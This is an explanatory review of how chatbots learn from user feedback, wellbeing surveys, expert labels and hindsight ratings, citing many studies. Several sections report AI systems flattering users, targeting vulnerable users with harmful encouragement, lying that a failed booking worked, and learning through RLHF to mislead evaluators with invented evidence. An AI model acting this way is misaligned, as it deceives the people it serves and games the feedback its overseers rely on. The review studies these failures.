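Nie and colleagues responded by setting a limit of 65% on the reward model's preference for a new version, and say later versions stayed within it. But they report 68.1% for version 14, one of the most successful, and version 11 had also done very well at 66.5%. The disagreement between the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning sign, although one failure is too little evidence to establish a rule.

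In the end, the team used predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation only to help rank candidate answers. The system generates several answers to a message and keeps the best one if it scores above a threshold, and the next model learns to imitate it. This limits the damage, because the winning answer has to be one that an existing model would already give, but it doesn't remove the pressure. Han and colleagues' training also repeatedly chose the best of four answers, and after roughly 10,000 steps it had produced the goodbyes. The effect probably depends on how much weight the signal gets and how often the process repeats.

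### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

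This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs ratings, so we can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Nie and colleagues connect the episode with thumbs-up given at the end of chats, but OpenAI doesn't say when users gave their ratings.

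OpenAI did not catch the problem before releasing the update. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' positive reaction.

That trial was a weak check on the new reward because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of data that the reward used. If flattery earns thumbs-up, a model trained on these ratings will flatter people and then do well in a trial that counts them. The same problem affects Han and colleagues' proposal to use predicted love reactions to block bad updates. They recommend also checking helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately, which matters because a flattering model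 would probably pass the check based on love reactions.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let expert testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain how it would measure that.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Flattery affects all of a chatbot's users, so the developer has a good chance of noticing it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied the more worrying possibility that a chatbot could learn to treat people differently depending on what they would reward.

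They trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered four situations:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage them |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or talk them out of the trip |
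| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved well at first in almost all of these situations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

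In the first situation, the researchers then made most users disapprove of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. We should expect this from the reward, because encouraging everyone would annoy the other 98%, while encouraging only the 2% gains their approval without losing anyone else's.

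Standard tests hardly detected the change. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often stayed the same, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but sometimes had side effects. With this filter, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but discouraged people from making them, for example by asking if they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

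The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They concede that the third situation is unrealistic. They also wrote vulnerability into the users' backgrounds, often making it easy to spot, although they report that the result doesn't depend on describing users as gullible. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify vulnerable users who reveal themselves and reward harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how common such users are.

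Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that might lead someone to believe falsehoods, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and the pattern was similar across topics.

The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had already happened. Approval was well below average among users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, but above average among those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Harm can apparently lower users' ratings, but only if they recognise it as harm.

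The sample has the usual problem that users chose whether to rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn that it may contain a disproportionate share of troubling conversations. Approval for regretted messages is also low partly because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify them. And we can't see how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Anthropic's own reward model didn't show the users' apparent preference. When the researchers used it to choose among answers to 360 prompts designed to bring out harmful answers, the share of harmful answers changed little.

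### Buttons and surveys

A survey lets the researcher decide whom to ask and when. A developer can pick conversations at random and ask those users whether the answer helped, instead of waiting for someone to feel strongly enough to press a button. Milli, Carroll and colleagues similarly asked Twitter users about every tweet in a set, including the ones they would have scrolled past.

People can ignore surveys too, so surveys don't eliminate selection bias. But the developer knows who received an invitation and can send reminders, offer payment or check whether those who replied had different kinds of conversations from those who didn't. With a feedback button, users choose both whether to give feedback and which answers to give it on.

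Surveys also let researchers check a person's answers against each other, which a developer can't do with a single thumbs-up. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people from giving chatbots good feedback, asked two questions about each obstacle. The answers to each pair were reasonably consistent, scoring between about 0.70 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is the most consistent.

A thumbs-up usually records a reaction within seconds, while a survey can arrive the next day, when the user may know whether the advice was any good but may have forgotten which answer the question refers to. A rating of the whole conversation also can't show which message led to the rating.

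The biggest drawback of surveys is cost. Nam and colleagues consider them informative but too expensive to run on a large scale, and nobody would answer a questionnaire after every message. A sensible compromise is to use a small random survey to interpret the button counts. In the earlier example, a survey might show that 70% of users were pleased. The developer could combine this with the 280 thumbs-up and 360 thumbs-down per 100,000 answers to calculate that disappointed users are three times as likely as pleased users to press a button, and correct later counts accordingly. The survey would need repeating after each update, because a new model can change how often people press the buttons.

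### The case for listening to users

Despite these problems, there are good reasons not to rely only on hired annotators. Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. An annotator can judge whether a message to a grieving friend is polite, but the user knows the friend and can better judge whether it is right for them. User feedback is also practically free, arrives continuously and can show how people's wishes differ.

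Annotators can be swayed by flattery too, and version 12 suggests that models can overfit annotators' judgements. But Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot may know a lot about a user, while it usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

Reward models can learn from ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up, almost as well as from the comparisons of two answers they are normally trained on. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred than one trained on the full comparisons. But the labels came from annotators who had judged every pair, so the test left out the hardest part of using real users' ratings,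 which is that almost nobody gives one.

Negative feedback may be the easiest to use safely. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Nam and colleagues suggest using signs of frustration to choose conversations for people to review. A reviewer can then work out whether the answer was wrong, the user misunderstood it, or the chatbot was right to refuse.

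## Can wellbeing be measured well enough to train on?

A thumbs-up shows at most that an answer pleased somebody, but a developer may care more about whether a chatbot makes its users' lives better. Surveys can measure wellbeing well enough to compare large groups of people. Using them to label single answers is much harder, because they are noisy and one answer rarely changes a person's life much.

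### Asking people how their lives are going

Researchers usually measure wellbeing by asking people about it, in one of three ways:

- Life satisfaction questions ask people to judge their lives as a whole. Some surveys use a single question, while the Satisfaction With Life Scale averages people's agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life".
- Questions about yesterday ask how happy, worried or tired people felt the day before. In a longer version, the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the day into episodes and rate their feelings in each.
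- Momentary reports ask people how they feel right now, at irregular intervals. They depend least on memory, but they are expensive and demand a lot of participants.

*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) uses two surveys of about 4,000 American adults, taken 27 days apart on average. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) reports on 229 working women in Texas who described two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* (Finne, Nowak and Razum, 2025) gives figures for the questions in a large German panel.

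| Measure | Time between answers | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five-item life satisfaction scale (Kapteyn and colleagues) | 27 days on average | 0.79 |
| Single life satisfaction question (Kapteyn and colleagues) | 27 days on average | 0.67 |
| Single life satisfaction question (Krueger and Schkade) | Two weeks | 0.59 |
| Single life satisfaction question (Finne and colleagues) | One year | 0.66 |
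| Happiness yesterday (Kapteyn and colleagues) | 27 days on average | 0.57 |
| Anxiety yesterday (Kapteyn and colleagues) | 27 days on average | 0.45 |
| Good minus bad feelings over a reconstructed day (Krueger and Schkade) | Two weeks | 0.64 |
| Momentary happiness, from an earlier study (Krueger and Schkade) | Weekday to weekend | 0.65 |
| Four questions on feelings in the past four weeks (Finne and colleagues) | Four to seven weeks | 0.54 |

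For life satisfaction, random error seems to explain most of the gap between these correlations and 1. The German correlation over a year is about the same as the American one over a month, and Krueger and Schkade cite a 1976 study in which answers given an hour apart correlated at only 0.40 to 0.66, though lives don't usually change much in an hour. The five-item scale is more reliable because some of the errors cancel out. For yesterday's feelings, even a perfect measure would give a correlation below 1, because people really do feel better on some days than others.

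Krueger and Schkade consider these measures reliable enough for much of the research that uses them, particularly research that compares group averages. Individual scores are far less precise. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of two points and the question's reliability is 0.67, the typical random error in one person's answer is 2 × √(1 − 0.67), or about 1.1 points.

A developer would also have to decide which kind of wellbeing to improve. Kapteyn and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more satisfied with their lives, but found no consistent link between income and how people had felt the day before. Good and bad feelings were also partly independent, so a chatbot could make people happier without making them less worried.

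### What else affects the answers

Mood can influence how people judge their whole lives. Krueger and Schkade cite research in which reported life satisfaction changed with the day's weather, or when people found a dime before filling in a questionnaire. Other studies they cite attribute 4% to 34% of the variation in wellbeing scores to the situation people were in when they answered. Some of the famous examples may be unreliable, though. Kapteyn and colleagues cite a large study by Lucas and Lawless that found no effect of weather.

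Question order also affects answers. In the American panel, a question about yesterday's happiness came right after one about life satisfaction, and the answers resembled life satisfaction scores more than reports of yesterday's feelings. Kapteyn and colleagues suspect that some people were still judging their lives as a whole.

Reliability also depends on the answer options. The retest correlation for yesterday's happiness was 0.36 when people could answer only yes or no, but about 0.50 when they had five or seven options. Even with the same options, two equally contented people may choose different numbers, such as 7 and 9. This is less of a problem in a randomised trial, because chance spreads cautious and generous scorers across the groups.

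Training on wellbeing reports would make these distortions worse. A chatbot that talked to people just before a survey could raise their scores by cheering them up for ten minutes, or by getting them to list what they were grateful for. The developer would see higher reported life satisfaction even if nothing in people's lives had improved.

### Checking with friends

One way to check a self-report of wellbeing is to ask people who know the person well. *Autonomy support for the academic goal pursuit and subjective well-being* (Audet, Dubois and colleagues, 2023), a study of students with disabilities, cites several studies in which such reports support people's own accounts. It also cites supporting evidence from clinical interviews, writing samples and tests of whether people remember more good or bad events. So answers to wellbeing questions reflect more than passing moods or random choices.

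Such support shows only that the two reports tend to rise and fall together, not that they agree. Random error also limits how strongly they can correlate. The highest correlation we should expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a person's report and a friend's each have a reliability of 0.67, we shouldn't expect a correlation above 0.67, even if the friend knows exactly how the person's life is going.

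When a person's self-report and a friend's report disagree, it isn't obvious which to believe. A friend may notice that somebody has stopped going out but not know that they worry at night. The handbook chapter *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* points out that subjective wellbeing is by definition a person's own evaluation of their life. A friend's report can therefore support a self-report but can't replace it. Labels from friends would also be expensive to collect for a chatbot with millions of users.

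### Can experts label distress in conversations?

A chatbot company already has its users' conversations, so asking experts to judge them would be more convenient than surveying people. Outsiders often misread a writer's momentary emotions, but clinicians have relevant training. Signs of a crisis may also be easier to recognise than mild annoyance.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the largest published exercise. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot answers to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on AI. They judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

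How good this agreement is depends on the share of answers the clinicians called undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. The table shows Cohen's kappa for three possible shares, assuming every clinician called the same share undesirable.

| Share called undesirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if 71% agree | Kappa if 77% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
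| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The clinicians agreed with each other at best about as well as ordinary annotators comparing chatbot answers, and possibly much less. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the individual labels, because random labelling errors would only have shrunk the measured difference between them.

Independent research is less encouraging. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four AI models on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm. Agreement was low despite a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute training session, with intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists' scores differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about ADHD.

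The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the chatbot respected the limits of its role. One gave 92% of answers a 2 for this, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different but coherent ideas of good care, so averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

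That seems right about this question, but the low correlations may exaggerate the overall disagreement. The intraclass correlation is low when the scored items are very similar, even if the raters differ only slightly, and at least one psychiatrist's harm scores averaged close to one end of the scale. Some of the disagreement also looks fixable. Clinicians could record separately whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it suggested professional help, and they would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about which of these a good answer needs.

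*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to this. Its form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Six clinicians used the form to rate 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians per conversation, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. The published counts imply that two clinicians chose the same one of four ratings about 83% of the time.

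This is the best result for labels of this kind, but the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and they received feedback between rounds. When they disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the most harmful one. Using a shared form also gets people to apply the same rules, but it doesn't show that those rules protect anyone.

Two other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question:

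- In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from AI. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how far the AI soothed the user but 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user said.
- In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters reached an alpha of 0.76 on how far a model had recognised the problem, but only 0.35 on emotional support. A simple flag for referrals did even worse in the first round, at 0.17, so a yes-or-no question isn't always easy to answer consistently.

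Most of these labels describe the chatbot's behaviour, but a wellbeing label would have to describe the user. Bentley and colleagues provide a small test of labelling users, because they instructed the AI models playing the users to show a particular level of suicide risk. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level 72% of the time, and about 90% of the ratings that didn't match were below it. The models may not have followed their instructions, so this doesn't prove that the clinicians missed anything. With real users, there is no intended level to check the ratings against.

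### Why rare conditions cause false alarms

Experts can't read every conversation, so a company has to use software to find the ones that matter. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in reading anger from a scowl, because these signs are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it correctly flags 135 and wrongly flags about 1,000, so only 12% of its alarms are correct. For an equally accurate detector of psychosis and mania, about 6% of alarms would be correct.

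OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease. The problem also makes the estimates uncertain. If a detector flags 0.15% of users, and wrongly flags 0.1% of those who are fine, about two-thirds of its flags are false. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially.

False alarms are tolerable if they only lead a person to review the conversation, or the chatbot to gently ask whether the user is all right. They do more damage in training. If a developer penalised the chatbot whenever a conversation set off the detector, most penalties would involve users who weren't in danger, such as novelists working on a dark scene. The chatbot could reduce the penalties by avoiding difficult subjects, which would make it less useful to people in distress.

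### How much can one answer change a life?

Even a perfect survey would struggle to detect small effects. A common rule for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16/d²,

where n is the number of people needed in each group and d is the difference in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that a new version of a chatbot improves life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, which would be 0.1 points if the standard deviation were two points. The trial would need 16/0.05² = 6,400 people per group.

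Random error in the survey increases the number of people needed. A reliability of 0.67 shrinks the apparent difference to 0.05 × √0.67, or about 0.041, so the trial needs 6,400/0.67, or about 9,550 people per group. Researchers can reduce this number by asking the same question before the trial and adjusting for how satisfied people were at the start. If the two answers correlate at 0.67, about 5,300 people per group would be enough. A large company could run a trial of this size, but the trial would show only whether one version was better than another overall.

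If each person received 300 answers during the trial, and all contributed equally to the improvement, one answer's share would be 0.05/300, or about 0.00017 standard deviations. Detecting that would take 300² times as many people, or 576 million per group, even with a perfect survey. Some answers matter more than others, and one that stops somebody from making a dangerous decision could have a large effect. But the developer wouldn't know in advance which answers these were.

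A developer could instead search ordinary records for answers that tend to go with high wellbeing. But people in different situations ask different questions. Someone who has just lost a parent is likely to get gentle answers and to report low life satisfaction. A reward model trained on such records could learn to score gentle answers low, even though they didn't cause the low satisfaction.

### Trials of chatbots and wellbeing

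Several research teams have run weeks-long trials of chatbot use that compare groups of people. The most precise is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to form a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

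People rated the warmer versions as more engaging, but the advantage fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. The warmer versions also improved people's mood slightly more immediately after a conversation. But at the end of the month, the difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05). Kirk and colleagues also found that people with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

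This is strong evidence that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. It is weaker evidence about whether chatbots are good for people, because the main comparison was between different chatbots. Participants also had short, scheduled conversations. They came from the general population, so the average could hide harm or benefit to a vulnerable minority.

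Talking to a sycophantic chatbot may leave people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than talking to a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. People with the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but they rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

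They didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. This would be a real loss of satisfaction, but it also shows how a chatbot can change a wellbeing score by changing what people compare their lives with. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three. A developer who relied on those choices would pick the version that did worse on social satisfaction.

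*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could have caused these changes.

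Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. However, people chose how much to use it, and those who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. Some differences between text and voice appeared only after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, and these are harder to interpret because the voices led people to talk for longer.

Products designed for company or support may have different effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The same review describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot reported better wellbeing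 than those without it. Such apps often do more than chat, so a benefit might not come from the conversations. Flourish, which *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested in a six-week randomised trial, also gives people short wellbeing exercises.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to let software block AI assistants in their browsers for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. The longer block had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

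The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller changes in wellbeing. The result for loneliness is also fairly uncertain. By the simple rule, detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations takes 1,600 people per group. This trial had just over 300, although repeated surveys made it more sensitive than its size suggests. People knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% compared with 14%). But the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended.

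If the effect is real, labels on individual answers would probably miss it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. A chatbot's recipe may deservedly get a thumbs-up, but nothing in the conversation shows that the user would otherwise have asked a relative.

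## Do people judge better once they can see the outcome?

A wellbeing survey covers so much of a person's life that it can't show which of an AI system's answers helped. Asking what a particular answer led to is more practical. Someone who asks how to get wine out of a wool jumper could rate the advice as soon as they read it, or try it and rate it the next day, when they know whether the stain came out and whether the wool shrank. The later rating should depend less on how convincing the advice sounded.

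### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that convincing answers can fool people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward based on people's judgements. The researchers chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare approval with correctness. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

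They then trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. This reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

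Finally, 35 experienced readers and 10 students judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
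| Verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more correct, but people approved of them more. Approval rose even in the last column, which covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so wrong answers had become more persuasive. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer than before on programs, so they hadn't stopped trying. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

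The time limit made the reading task very hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Even on answers from before the training, evaluators did only slightly better than chance. The results therefore apply mainly to people who can't check an answer properly, though Wen and colleagues point out that companies often rely on feedback that people give in about a minute. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem.

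The models were small and are now old, but people still miss errors in newer systems' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible signs of failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

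None of these newer studies compares a model before and after training on approval, so they can't show whether such training still makes errors harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that it will, at least for AI-written research, because training on reviewers' feedback rewards work for appearing correct to them. The paper doesn't test this prediction experimentally.

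### Rating an answer in hindsight

Before their main experiment, the researchers behind *Looks Fine to Me* observed 12 users, who accepted plausible work and recognised their lapses only in retrospect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating at that later point. Their method has four steps:

1. A user asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A language model simulates what happens next.
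4. An evaluator rates the advice after seeing this outcome.

They tested the method mainly on shopping advice. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot is told that television A costs $1,860 and has 8K, that B costs $1,010 with no resolution given, and that C costs $1,438 and has 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, so the customer bought it. One trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

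The researchers could score each purchase because they had set the customer's requirements. A product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. C therefore scores 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In hindsight training, the simulated outcome depends on the product the customer chose, not on what the chatbot said about it. Claiming that television B has 8K can still persuade someone to buy it, but the evaluator then learns that it is unsuitable.

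In simulations with one small model, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true score of the purchases was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a positive true score (0.18).

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned each a shopping task with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot straight after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

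| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Seeing the outcome improved people's judgement of the two chatbots, one of which gave much worse advice. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two almost equally. Afterwards, the ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with how good their purchases were.

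The training labels came from a language model playing the customer. The researchers checked this substitute on ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each one. In every scenario, the majority preferred the chatbot the model picked, but ten scenarios are too few to show that this agreement would hold more widely.

### What hindsight can miss

The accuracy of simulated outcomes depends on the simulator. When Liang and colleagues used a smaller model to simulate outcomes, the true score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings. They argue that a customer's false expectations matter more than a simulator's errors because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors. That removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the chatbot will still learn to recommend cheap televisions too often if the simulator consistently underestimates how often they break.

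Shopping is also an easy case, because the outcome is whether a product has a particular feature. Predicting whether someone will be glad they changed careers would be much harder for a simulator.

Evaluators may also see too little of the outcome. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although it had information showing that a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer got the racks they wanted and never learned about the cheaper model, so even in hindsight they had no reason to complain.

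Waiting longer helps, but how much depends on how long an answer's effects last. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step lies between r_min and r_max. Liang and colleagues show that if people see the first N steps, the remaining consequences can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

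If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and about 0.05 when N is 50. So a short wait guarantees little when most of the consequences come later.

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but they arrive late and depend on more than the advice. Suppose good advice gets the wine out of the jumper 80% of the time, and bad advice works 50% of the time because some stains come out easily. If half of all advice is good and the stain comes out, the chance that the advice was good is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. A developer could average many outcomes, but the averages can mislead, as with wellbeing scores, if people with harder problems tend to get different advice.

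### How often experts agree on finished work

Real consequences are slow to appear, so developers often ask experts to judge finished work instead. These judgments are closer to an outcome than first impressions are, but a physician who approves of a chatbot's answer still hasn't seen what happened to the patient.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 186 physicians' 60,896 judgements of whether chatbots' medical answers met particular criteria. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing who or what had made them. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed AI agents' attempts at real freelance projects. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or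 social scientists reviewed 280 pieces of AI-assisted research.

| Study | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does this answer meet the criterion? | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better? | 71% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Would a reasonable client accept this work? | 94.4% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which of two AI agents did better, or is it a tie? | 56.9% |
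| *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* | Is this research feasible, credible and consistent? | Kappa of 0.67 |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The physicians judged a criterion to be met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for chance with the simple formula gives a kappa of roughly 0.37, slightly below the figures for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. HealthBench reported lower agreement, of 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" label equal weight.

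*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how closely physicians and AI models matched physicians' labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians' labels, the AI model GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.62. An AI grader can therefore match physicians about as well as they match one another, but physicians' agreement with one another is modest.

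The professionals in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison, yet their 71% agreement was in the same range as that of annotators who compare chatbot answers. The work they compared came from much harder tasks, which averaged seven hours of expert work. The 71% also includes half credit for cases where one person declared a tie and the other picked a side. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

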